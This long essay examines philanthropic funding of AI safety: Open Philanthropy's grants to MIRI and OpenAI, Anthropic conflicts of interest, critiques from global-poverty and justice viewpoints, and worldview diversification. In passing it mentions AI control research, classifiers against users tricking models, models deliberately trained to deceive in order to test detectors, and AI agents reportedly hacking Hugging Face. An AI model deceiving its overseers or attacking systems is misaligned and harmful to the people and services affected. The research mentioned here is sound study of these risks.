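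It gave the smaller sum partly because its staff distrusted their own verdict. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews were weak evidence either way. But any group could defend itself against a bad review like this, so a funder who accepts the defence needs some other reason to give.

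Open Philanthropy had several reasons for funding MIRI. MIRI had written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001 and had inspired other researchers. Its staff were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches, which made them useful critics. Part of the money was a reward for the time they had spent on the review. But Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic style had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, which would have made the risk harder to reduce.

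The staff wrote that they were unlikely to renew the grant for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research. The next year, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the annual amount it had declined to give. The main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical uncertainty by an outstanding machine learning researcher. The advisers' opinions still left the staff sceptical on balance. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). The three grants total $6.9 million.

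Under hits-based giving, one expert's enthusiasm is a fair reason to make a speculative grant, but it is weak evidence that the work lowers the risk. If each of 13 reviewers independently has a 5 percent chance of being enthusiastic about worthless research, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one of them will be.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, of $10 million a year for three years. The total was 60 times the size of its first grant to MIRI. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research and the study of future policy problems.

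Open Philanthropy's staff said openly that they wanted influence over OpenAI more than anything the money would buy. They thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked only on the risks. They also had some doubts about OpenAI, which had stressed distributing AI widely at its launch. They thought this might prove either a good strategy or a dangerous one, and as a partner Open Philanthropy could argue the point from inside.

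Hoffman wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, OpenAI must be getting something else, which he called "mutual validation". This weakens any defense of the grant that rests on how little difference the money made. OpenAI's backers had already committed $1 billion, so the $30 million added only 3 percent, and OpenAI would almost certainly have gone ahead without it. But approval from a leading safety funder may have helped it recruit talented people who would otherwise have stayed away.

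Critics later made a more serious charge, that OpenAI had sped up AI development and left the world less time to prepare. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress was bad, all else being equal, but said that OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He considered it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world, and did not accept that the grant had been.

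Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year of lost preparation adds one percentage point to the chance that AI kills everyone. Bringing powerful AI forward by a single day would then cause about 225,000 deaths in expectation. The same $30 million would save about 6,700 lives through GiveWell's charities, so even a tiny acceleration would outweigh that benefit. If Karnofsky's presence on the board lowered the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, it saved 820,000 lives in expectation, enough to offset three and a half days of acceleration, but nobody has measured either effect.

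Later events at OpenAI were not very encouraging. Karnofsky sat on the board until 2021. Dario and Daniela Amodei left in late 2020 with several colleagues to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial and neglecting safety research. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. Wiblin guessed that OpenAI had kept perhaps 40 percent of its early promises. These events suggest that a board seat gave less lasting control than one might have hoped, though they don't show that OpenAI would have been just as safe without Karnofsky. Karnofsky told Wiblin that he had become less positive about unusual governance structures.

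### Safety-minded people and the race

Anthropic's founders, many of its staff and some of its early investors were also people worried about AI. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, invested $500 million in Anthropic before the exchange collapsed, and the sale of that stake later raised $884 million to repay FTX's customers. Critics argue that Anthropic's efforts to stay at the front of AI development encourage other companies to race, which may cancel out the value of its safety research.

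Karnofsky replies that most AI developers in the race don't want to slow down. Refusing to litter makes sense if others will do the same, but he thinks rivals would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. If everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow only slightly and the remaining developers would care less about the danger. He would like AI to advance more slowly, but thinks this withdrawal would do more harm than good.

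Karnofsky sees several advantages in having a safety-minded company among the leading AI companies. It can make safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. If its reputation attracts talented staff, competitors have a reason to behave better. It can also study the most powerful systems directly and publish what it finds. He admits that competing while putting safety first is hard, and that a few years earlier he wasn't sure it was possible. He believes Anthropic has managed it so far but may not continue to.

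This is a better argument for staying in the race than for having helped to start it. By 2025 there were many well-funded developers, so one fewer might have changed little. But in 2017 Open Philanthropy could name only two organisations that clearly combined top researchers with the aim of building transformative AI, and it supported one of them. Google already owned the other, DeepMind, so there would probably have been some kind of race anyway. The disagreement is about how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of these companies and how much safer they will make it, and people who work for them are badly placed to judge either.

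### Family ties and company money

Karnofsky has long-standing personal ties to the companies. When Open Philanthropy announced the OpenAI grant, it disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. The disclosure was frank, but the conflict of interest remained, because Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers' views in deciding which AI companies mattered most, and two of those advisers worked for the company it chose. Five months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about such relationships.

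Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, nine months after leaving Open Philanthropy. Anthropic didn't announce the hire, but Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported it the following month in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, after Karnofsky updated his LinkedIn profile. Anthropic confirmed that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for managing the risks of powerful models.

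Wiblin asked Karnofsky about his family's stake in the company, which Wiblin put in the tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern completely legitimate. He said he had never cared much about money but didn't expect anyone to take his word for it. He joined the company partly because nonprofits offer neutrality, and nobody would consider him neutral wherever he worked. By March 2026, each of the seven co-founders held shares worth roughly $6.8 billion, based on figures in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

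If they keep those pledges, much of the money for checking on Anthropic may come from its own employees. The company's revised scaling policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the kind of nonprofit that might do these reviews.

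Nonprofits working on AI differ on whether to take money from AI companies and their staff. METR refuses money from the companies and their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks what AI systems can do, accepts money from the companies. Transformer found that MIRI and two other safety groups had no published policy on gifts from AI developers' employees.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Outsiders can't easily check the charge, since a funder might also turn the group down because it thinks the campaign is ineffective. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, denies that it is "the Anthropic Foundation". Transformer, which has covered these conflicts of interest, has disclosed one of its own, because Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

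### What the money has produced

The most widely adopted safety research is probably reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers people prefer. Karnofsky lists it among the methods meant to make AI less likely to do things nobody intended, but he acknowledges that some people see its popularity as proof that it is really a commercial invention. Both descriptions may be right, because a method that makes a chatbot follow instructions makes it safer to use and easier to sell, and higher sales pay for more powerful models.

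Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are closer to pure safety work. They make it much harder for users to trick a model into giving dangerous help. They are good evidence that a safety-minded developer can produce useful tools, but weaker evidence that grants can, since a company did the work.

Redwood Research is a better test of what donors can achieve. Coefficient Giving helped start this nonprofit laboratory, which is known for research on AI control, or how to use an AI safely even if it is trying to cause harm. After a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the attack. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that such expertise clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. He also said that governments' AI safety institutes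 have struggled to keep staff, and that regulators might later hire people donors had supported. So a capable independent team was ready when one was needed, though it investigated the attack and did not prevent it.

Berger thinks the early bets on AI have "aged really well". In one sense they have, because AI became powerful sooner than most people expected and some of the predicted problems have appeared. But predicting problems correctly does not show that donations reduce the risk. Open Philanthropy's staff claimed much less than Berger when they reviewed their 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute.

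Some of the research has at least become easier to check. Karnofsky says that a few years ago most people in the field could do little except raise awareness or theorise, but now they can often tell whether they have solved the problem they set themselves. For instance, researchers can deliberately train a model to deceive people and then see whether a new method detects the deception. This is a better test than asking experts whether a paper looks impressive. However, a method that catches planted deception might still miss deception that nobody intended the model to learn.

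### The next dollar in 2026

In 2015 Open Philanthropy could list only five organisations that worked on risks from AI. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. On the usual assumption of diminishing returns, an extra dollar achieves about a third as much at this year's level of spending as at last year's.

That calculation assumes that the problem has stayed the same, and Coefficient Giving's staff think it has become more urgent. Their *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that money is worth more today than in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. Jeff Kaufman, who investigated AI risk in 2017, has made a related argument about the Anthropic fortunes, that donations to a cause are worth more this year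 if a great deal of money is coming to it next year. One estimate that Berger discussed with Smith implies around $40 billion a year in new giving across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned.

The supply of projects has grown as well. In 2023, Karnofsky was asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast what effective altruists could do with ten times as much money, and he said he wasn't even sure what they would do with the money they had. Two and a half years later he had a list of 39 projects he wanted to see. But Coefficient Giving now says that staff time is the main limit on its growth and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A donor who can do the work may therefore be more useful than one who can only give money.

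A donor who supports a project that Coefficient Giving would have funded anyway mostly saves Coefficient Giving money. A better reason to give is to fund good work that it has missed or rejected. In October 2025 it called for more funders, conceding that it supplied a large share of the money in AI safety and saying that it wanted others to correct its blind spots. Groups that campaign to halt AI development are an obvious candidate for donors who think a halt would help. Parts of the field are still neglected in that sense, though the field as a whole is much less so.

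Coefficient Giving is also deciding faster. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the main investigator. It recently approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, 12 days after the first conversation. In 2016, its staff consulted eight academics and four advisers and held a day-long meeting before giving MIRI $500,000. The staff know the field much better now, and delay is harmful if powerful AI is close. But a quick decision also leaves less time to notice how a project could backfire, which is a serious concern if the odds that a project helps are anywhere near as poor as Karnofsky thinks.

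Karnofsky still thinks AI is probably the most valuable cause to work on, though not by "orders and orders of magnitude", because so much of the work could do harm. When he was building GiveWell, some people told him that working there made no sense for anyone who understood AI. He believes they were wrong even by their own standards, since GiveWell's success ended up helping AI safety.

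## Objections to putting speculative risks ahead of people in need now

By GiveWell's estimates, a donor who gives $4,500 to an AI project could have saved one life, on average, by giving it to a top charity instead. Critics of effective altruism have objected to this choice for more than a decade. Some doubt effective altruists' reasons for it, and others think it would be wrong even if those reasons were good.

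### Motive and evidence

In the summer of 2015 Dylan Matthews, a Vox columnist who shared effective altruism's aims, spent a weekend at the movement's conference on Google's campus in Mountain View, California. He came away worried, according to *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (NextBillion, 2015), an extract from his report. Several people had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" compared with the danger of extinction. They based this on Bostrom's calculation about future lives, according to his account, which Philanthropy Daily (2015) quotes. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) reproduces a passage saying that when Matthews expressed doubts, the usual answer was that even an infinitesimal chance of protecting 10⁵² future people was worth more than any reduction in poverty.

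In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), Matthews complains that these ideas increasingly reflected the "class position and interests" of the movement's members, many of them white men in the technology industry. He thought the ideas had caught on because computer scientists had persuaded each other that the world needed more computer science.

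Later that year the philosopher Amia Srinivasan made a similar point in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a review of a book by MacAskill. She noted that Thiel, Tallinn and Musk all paid for research on existential risk, and asked who wouldn't want to believe that their work had overwhelming humanitarian significance.

Some critics say that people worry about AI risk because the cause flatters them. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* replies that critics call people who worry about AI self-serving if they are computer scientists and uninformed if they aren't. Yudkowsky wanted to build AI before he turned to making it safe, and Bostrom started as a philosopher. A reader added that anyone could make the same accusation against people who began with animals or poverty and then promoted those causes. Karnofsky doesn't fit the accusation well either, since he spent years resisting the case for AI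 risk.

A bad motive for holding a belief affects how much other people should trust that belief, even though it can't make the belief false. If programmers would have taken up AI risk whether or not the danger was real, a donor can learn very little about the danger from how many programmers worry about it.

Srinivasan's objection about evidence is more serious. She thought that if a model can put a number on anything, people can use it to get the answer they want. MacAskill had helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics. He put her odds of becoming an MP at one in thirty, based on the record of similar students, and the expected value of running at £8 million. Srinivasan asked how the same method would value a career as an anti-capitalist revolutionary. Someone would have to guess the probability and the value of an unrecognisably different world. Effective altruists make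 guesses of that kind about AI, so it is fair to ask why they don't also calculate the value of a revolution.

In reply, MIRI and *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) repeated Yudkowsky's point that the case for AI safety doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. But a commenter who had also been at the conference confirmed that people there did argue from tiny probabilities.

*A response to Matthews on AI Risk* also quotes a comparison by Rob Wiblin to show that small odds can be worth taking. A volunteer in an American presidential campaign has perhaps a one in 100,000 to one in 10 million chance of changing the result, yet nobody calls volunteering irrational. However, a volunteer can estimate those odds from past vote totals, while a donor to AI safety has no past catastrophes to count. Another reader said he still lacked a good argument that anyone had a credible chance of changing the outcome.

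Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the movement, gave a more conciliatory answer. *Effective altruism is a big tent* calls it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of the poor and accepts that Matthews's complaint about self-congratulation was partly true. It also says that people focused on AI were in the minority. But 34th Street (2026), a student magazine, reported in April that a plurality of the movement's efforts went to preventing extinction by AI. Matthews was therefore right about the movement's direction. GiveWell kept recommending health programmes, however, so his complaint applies to its offshoot and the wider movement.

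### Claims of justice

Even if the sums do favour AI, some philosophers would still object to weighing the total of many people's small benefits against a child's life. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagined that Jones, who works at a television station, is trapped under equipment and suffering painful electric shocks. To free him immediately, his colleagues must interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thought they should do so however many people were watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's. He denied that many weak complaints add up to a stronger one.

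In GiveWell's example from Nigeria, $3,000 of malaria medicine protects 498 children and prevents about 1.3 deaths, so it lowers each child's risk of dying by about 0.26 percentage points. If $1 billion of AI work lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, as assumed earlier, then $3,000 lowers everyone's risk by about one in 3.3 billion. Across 8.2 billion people, that is an expected 2.5 lives saved, more than the medicine saves. But the medicine lowers each child's risk nearly nine million times as much as the AI work lowers any one person's.

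The best reply is that the victims of a catastrophe would be real people too, and each would lose as much as a child who dies of malaria. Nobody can identify them in advance, but that is also true of the children whom malaria medicine will save.

The objection also depends on the size of the gift. A $1 billion programme lowers each person's risk by 0.01 percentage points, which is only 26 times less than the medicine does for a child. At the same rate, $100 billion would lower it by one percentage point, nearly four times more than the medicine does. It would be strange if 33 million donors were each wrong to give $3,000 but could rightly give the same money together. So the objection is strongest against spending on AI that would never lower anyone's risk by much, however many donors gave.

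Srinivasan had a different complaint about fairness. MacAskill had visited a hospital in Addis Ababa for women with fistula, an injury from childbirth, and hugged some of the patients. He later decided not to give to the hospital's main charitable backer, because he thought that would be unfair to people he could help more elsewhere. Srinivasan asked whether it wasn't just as unfair to the women with fistula that their condition cost too much to be "worth" treating. Her objection applies to GiveWell as much as to AI funders, since GiveWell also passes over people who are expensive to help.

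Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* goes further and rejects impartiality, arguing that people naturally and rightly care more about their own children than about strangers. A reader who agrees has less reason to fund either AI safety or mosquito nets in Africa.

Other critics have asked who decides which risks come first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions why existential risk should take priority, and quotes a complaint that wealthy people in the global North plan to reduce future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It gives the example of misinformation in Kenya, which was a problem before chatbots existed. But an AI catastrophe would kill Kenyans too, and they have had almost no say in whether companies in California build the technology. Their lack of say gives anyone who cares about global justice a reason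 to object, though it is a better argument for regulating the companies than for any particular research grant.

### Power and insularity

Few people criticised effective altruism when it was small. *How effective altruism went from a niche movement* quotes a 2022 article in which Matthews remarked that philosophers who gave away modest incomes hardly seemed worth attacking, but that a multi-billion-dollar movement seeking influence in American politics was a different matter. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) describes one such attempt, in which Carrick Flynn, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, ran unsuccessfully for Congress in Oregon with $11 million in support from a political committee that Sam Bankman-Fried had set up. One constituent called Flynn "Mr. Creepy Funds", and he had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections.

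The most detailed criticism of this kind came from Cremer and Kemp, two existential risk researchers. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated their field. Its followers define an existential catastrophe as the loss of an enormous amount of future value, measured by utilitarian, longtermist and transhumanist standards. (Transhumanists want to use technology to greatly extend human abilities.) In the 2024 book version, Cremer and Kemp added that most people don't hold these values and that the approach suits the interests of elites who are contributing to the risk.

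Cremer and Kemp also looked at who paid for the research. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given more than $14 million to Bostrom's institute and $196 million to work on risks from AI, so a researcher who disagreed with its outlook had few other sources of funding. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described how she and Kemp had lost sleep, friends and mentors over the paper, partly because of arguments about whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. Fear of losing a grant can silence people even if the funder would never have punished them.

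A defender can reply that no charity's donors represent humanity, and that people with different values can usefully specialise. A longtermist may also think that a majority of people alive today would neglect future people, who have no vote. These replies are convincing for ordinary research, but less so when donors try to influence laws that everyone must live with. Open Philanthropy did not need the public's permission to fund computer science, but it needed a better answer when it supported policy work. Cremer and Kemp's criticism is about how people should study and manage the risk, not whether AI is dangerous.

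Thorstad has complained of too much deference to a few authorities within effective altruism. A simple formula shows why this matters. If the errors in n people's estimates have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as reliable as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. Twenty people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about two. Karnofsky's estimate of when transformative AI might arrive relied on a small group of friends, so their agreement told him less than the same agreement among strangers would have.

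Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, object to the ideas behind both the AI companies and the safety movement. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of philosophies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. In TIME's summary of their case, these philosophies have links to eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that the racism, class prejudice and contempt for disabled people of twentieth-century eugenics survive among those who want to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps these people escape accountability.

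The history of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. An AI system could still escape human control even if everything is right in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the page about the paper on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute. But Gebru and Torres also make a practical proposal that doesn't depend on the history, which is that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible, instead of a machine that is supposed to know everything. People who think AGI is likely to kill everyone have an even stronger reason to want that.

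Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, attacked effective altruism in Wired in 2024, at about the time of Bankman-Fried's sentencing. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, called the essay one of two "mighty takedowns" but found a reply by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew sensible. Much of Wenar's case was about aid to poor countries. John Q (2024), in *Wenar on why you shouldn’t try to help poor people*, identified its central premise as the claim that development aid, whether from governments, older charities or effective altruists, generally does more harm than good. For example, some people use mosquito nets for fishing, which may lead to overfishing. The philosopher Alice Crary (2024) cited Wenar to support a milder point, that a successful trial doesn't guarantee a programme will work in real life.

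*On Leif Wenar's absurdly unconvincing critique of effective altruism* replies that a long list of side effects doesn't show that bed nets do more harm than good overall. One reader agreed but still thought Wenar was right that effective altruists pay too little attention to side effects and perverse incentives.

Wenar's argument is awkward for anyone who wants donors to return from AI to malaria, because if health aid often backfires, GiveWell's charities lose some of their advantage. That doesn't make AI projects any better, though, and Karnofsky thinks those projects backfire nearly half the time.

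### Attention to the harms AI already causes

People who want action on biased software, deepfakes or surveillance have a separate complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from these problems. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors thought such talk encouraged countries to race each other and let a few technology executives dominate the discussion. Thorstad argued in 2024 that companies also use talk of extinction to look responsible while they avoid dealing with the harm they are already doing.

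Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, went through these claims and found little evidence for most of them. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT explained this better than warnings about extinction did. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. They accepted that there were some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. (One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer.)

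The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants saw five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

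| Effect of reading about existential risk | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the last row shows any sign of distraction. The drop of 0.42 just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. The increases in concern about present harms were also unreliable. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses the study to argue that one worry about AI tends to add to another, but the results are too mixed to show that. They do make it unlikely that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job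 losses, which worried participants more than extinction did in every group.

The study's participants saw only a few headlines, which can't reproduce years of news coverage, and they weren't in charge of a budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, notes that the study leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. That question matters more to donors. People can worry about two things at once, but a foundation with a fixed budget that gives more to AI safety must give less to something else, and a researcher who takes a job in AI safety has less time to study hiring software.

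Two other surveys are evidence against the claim that fear of extinction has crowded out everything else. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most promising themes for getting people involved. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of risk worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8 percent picked, while 22.1 percent picked disinformation and 21.6 percent picked dangerous capabilities. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent. Neither side can therefore claim that experts as a group share its priorities.

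Some work may help with both kinds of problem. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does to society and politics now could make other existential risks worse. For instance, a country whose citizens no longer believe any news would find it harder to respond to an engineered pandemic. A donor who accepts this could support work against disinformation for its long-term effect, though nobody has estimated how large that effect is.

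### If the risk were shown to be high

If scientists with no ties to effective altruism found convincing evidence of a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within 20 years, the motives of the people who first raised the alarm would hardly matter any more. The argument from justice would also weaken, because the children who take GiveWell's malaria medicine would be in danger too, and their risk from AI would be nearly 40 times the risk that a season of medicine removes. But a donor would still have to show that money could reduce the danger. If it couldn't, letting a child die of malaria to pay for the attempt would be as hard to justify as it is now.

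The objections about power would become stronger if a few companies were exposing everyone to a serious chance of death, because it would matter a great deal who had the right to accept that risk for others. A small circle of donors and their advisers would be a poor substitute for a public decision, even if they had been right about the danger. They might also be the only people ready to act, which would make their influence harder to resist.

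Srinivasan's objection to impartial calculation would apply almost unchanged if the risk were higher. She thinks a person should stay with a grieving friend because it is a friend who is grieving, not because the person has already done enough good elsewhere. With a higher risk, the person could do more good by leaving to earn money for charity, but she doesn't accept that as the right way to decide. On her view, someone who had promised to support a particular clinic would still have a reason to keep paying for it.

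## How money and opinion are now divided between causes

A large funder can support work on both malaria and AI. Open Philanthropy continued to fund both, and Karnofsky explained why in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He defined a worldview as a set of debatable beliefs, about morality, facts or how to handle uncertainty, that favours a certain kind of giving. Worldview diversification means putting substantial money behind every worldview the funder finds highly plausible, instead of giving everything to the one that looks best.

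### Why Karnofsky wouldn't back only the best bet

Karnofsky began with the case against his own policy, using hens as his example. GiveWell estimated at the time that mosquito nets saved a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages freed 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gets two years that are 25 percent better, the equivalent of one year of hen life costs a cent. The campaigns are then 10,000 times as good as nets for someone who values a hen's year as much as a person's, 100 times as good for someone who values it a hundredth as much, and worthless for someone who gives hens no weight. Hardly anyone's values would make the two about equal, so a donor who simply follows the estimates will nearly always give everything to one or the other.

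His main reply was that giving has diminishing returns. He guessed that in a field like AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten equal sums and ten worldviews. A single sum does 5 units of good if put behind the best worldview and 1 unit if put behind any other. Putting all ten sums behind the best does 5 × 2 = 10 units, while putting one behind each does 5 + 9 = 14.

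Spreading money across worldviews does more good than concentrating it only if the best worldview isn't too much better than the others. If it is k times as good as the others, concentrating does 2k units of good and spreading does k + 9, so concentrating is better when k is more than 9. Karnofsky acknowledged this limit. He said he tended to think of the plausible worldviews as roughly similar in value, but a longtermist who thinks $100 of AI safety work saves a trillion lives would not agree that they are similar.

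He also argued from fairness. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will spend some of it on the others' causes. Judged by their own values, the rich person would lose at most about half the good they could have done, and the others would gain far more. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this agreement to friends buying lottery tickets and promising to share the winnings. But nobody actually made the promise, and the result depends on whom one imagines taking part.

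Some of Karnofsky's reasons for funding several causes were practical. An organisation with staff in several fields can expand quickly in one of them if its leaders change their minds. A funder that backs ten long shots in different fields can also reasonably hope to see one succeed, which helps it judge its own record. He did not think any of this applied to someone who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to someone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

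### Separate pools of money

In a 2018 update, Open Philanthropy proposed dividing its money into "buckets". One would go toward improving the long-term future, one toward helping people in the next few decades, and one toward helping both people and animals over that same period. Each bucket would have its own standard for judging grants and for deciding whether to spend now or save.

Karnofsky expected the long-term pools to get at least half the money. His reasoning relied more on the value of future generations than his 2016 case for AI had. He now thought the chance was "easily over 10%" that he would eventually value preventing extinction at least a trillion times more than counting only present lives would suggest, though his intuitions still leaned against that view.

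About 10 percent would go to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky thought less than 1 percent would clearly be too little and more than half too much. He said that if he had spent less time thinking about AI, he would instinctively distrust a funder that didn't support this kind of charity. Other board members worried more that they might be deceiving themselves if they didn't support it. Tuna and Moskovitz, whose money it was, had the final decision.

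The update gives an example of how much good a funder can lose by splitting its money between worldviews. The funder is 80 percent confident in worldview A and 20 percent confident in worldview B, but B's best projects, if B is right, would do 1,000 times as much good as A's would if A is right. Suppose the funder has $100 million, and each $1 million does 1 unit of good if spent on A and A is right, 1,000 units if spent on B and B is right, and nothing otherwise.

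| Division of the money | Good done if A is right | Good done if B is right | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| $80 million to A, $20 million to B | 80 | 20,000 | 4,064 |
| All to B | 0 | 100,000 | 20,000 |

A donor who maximises expected value gives everything to B and accepts an 80 percent chance of achieving nothing. Dividing the money in proportion to confidence in each cause would certainly do some good, but it gives up about four-fifths of the expected total. Diminishing returns barely change the maximiser's allocation. Even if ten times the money always did twice the good, the maximiser would give A only about $37,000.

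A funder who wants to divide the money despite such unequal stakes needs a reason not to trust the table. Open Philanthropy's reason was that the two columns may have no common unit. Suppose there is an even chance that a chicken matters a hundredth as much as a person or not at all. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 1/200 of a person on average, so helping 200,000 chickens is as good as helping 1,000 people. Measured in chicken lives, a person is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other. The average is then astronomical too, and the chickens hardly count. The same beliefs therefore lead to opposite conclusions depending on the unit. Karnofsky found the first calculation more natural but knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

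Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current statement of the policy, treats this as the most compelling argument but accepts that it is controversial. It applies better to animals or unborn people than to AI grants in general, because two donors who both want to save people alive today, and disagree only about how far $1 billion would lower AI risk, already have a common unit.

In 2018, Open Philanthropy planned to give extra money to worldviews with more at stake, but less than the expected values alone would imply. Money could also move between the pools by agreement. For example, the long-term pool might get more if the risk of civilisation collapsing proved to be above an agreed level, and less if it proved low. A pool could also get money for a rare bargain. In one example, $1 million would give people 2 million more years of healthy life. That would be about 1,000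 times better than GiveWell's charities, but less than half as good as the campaigns for hens if a chicken counts for 1/200 of a person. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it anyway.

### Whether the shares are arbitrary

Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula for dividing its money among worldviews. It now lists four, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. If each got an equal share, going from three worldviews to four would cut each share from 33 to 25 percent, even if nothing about malaria or AI had changed. Open Philanthropy called equal division "blunt and unprincipled" for other reasons. Basing shares on how credible each worldview seems avoids this problem, but one careful person could easily put the credibility of longtermism at 20 percent and another at 50 percent.

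Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, made the more precise objection that fixed shares can leave every cause worse off. Suppose $1 million buys 10 units of health or 2 units of AI safety this year, and 5 units of health or 4 of AI safety next year. A funder who gives each cause $1 million a year ends up with 15 units of health and 6 of safety. A funder who spends $2 million on health this year and $2 million on safety next year gets 20 and 8, which is more of both.

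Sempere thought more elaborate versions of the policy could probably avoid this by letting the worldviews trade, though he regarded such fixes as hacks. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan already had part of a remedy, because each pool could choose when to spend. In the example, the health pool would spend early and the safety pool would wait, and they would reach 20 and 8 without anyone comparing health with safety. (The health pool would have to draw on next year's money, which a funder with a large fortune can do.)

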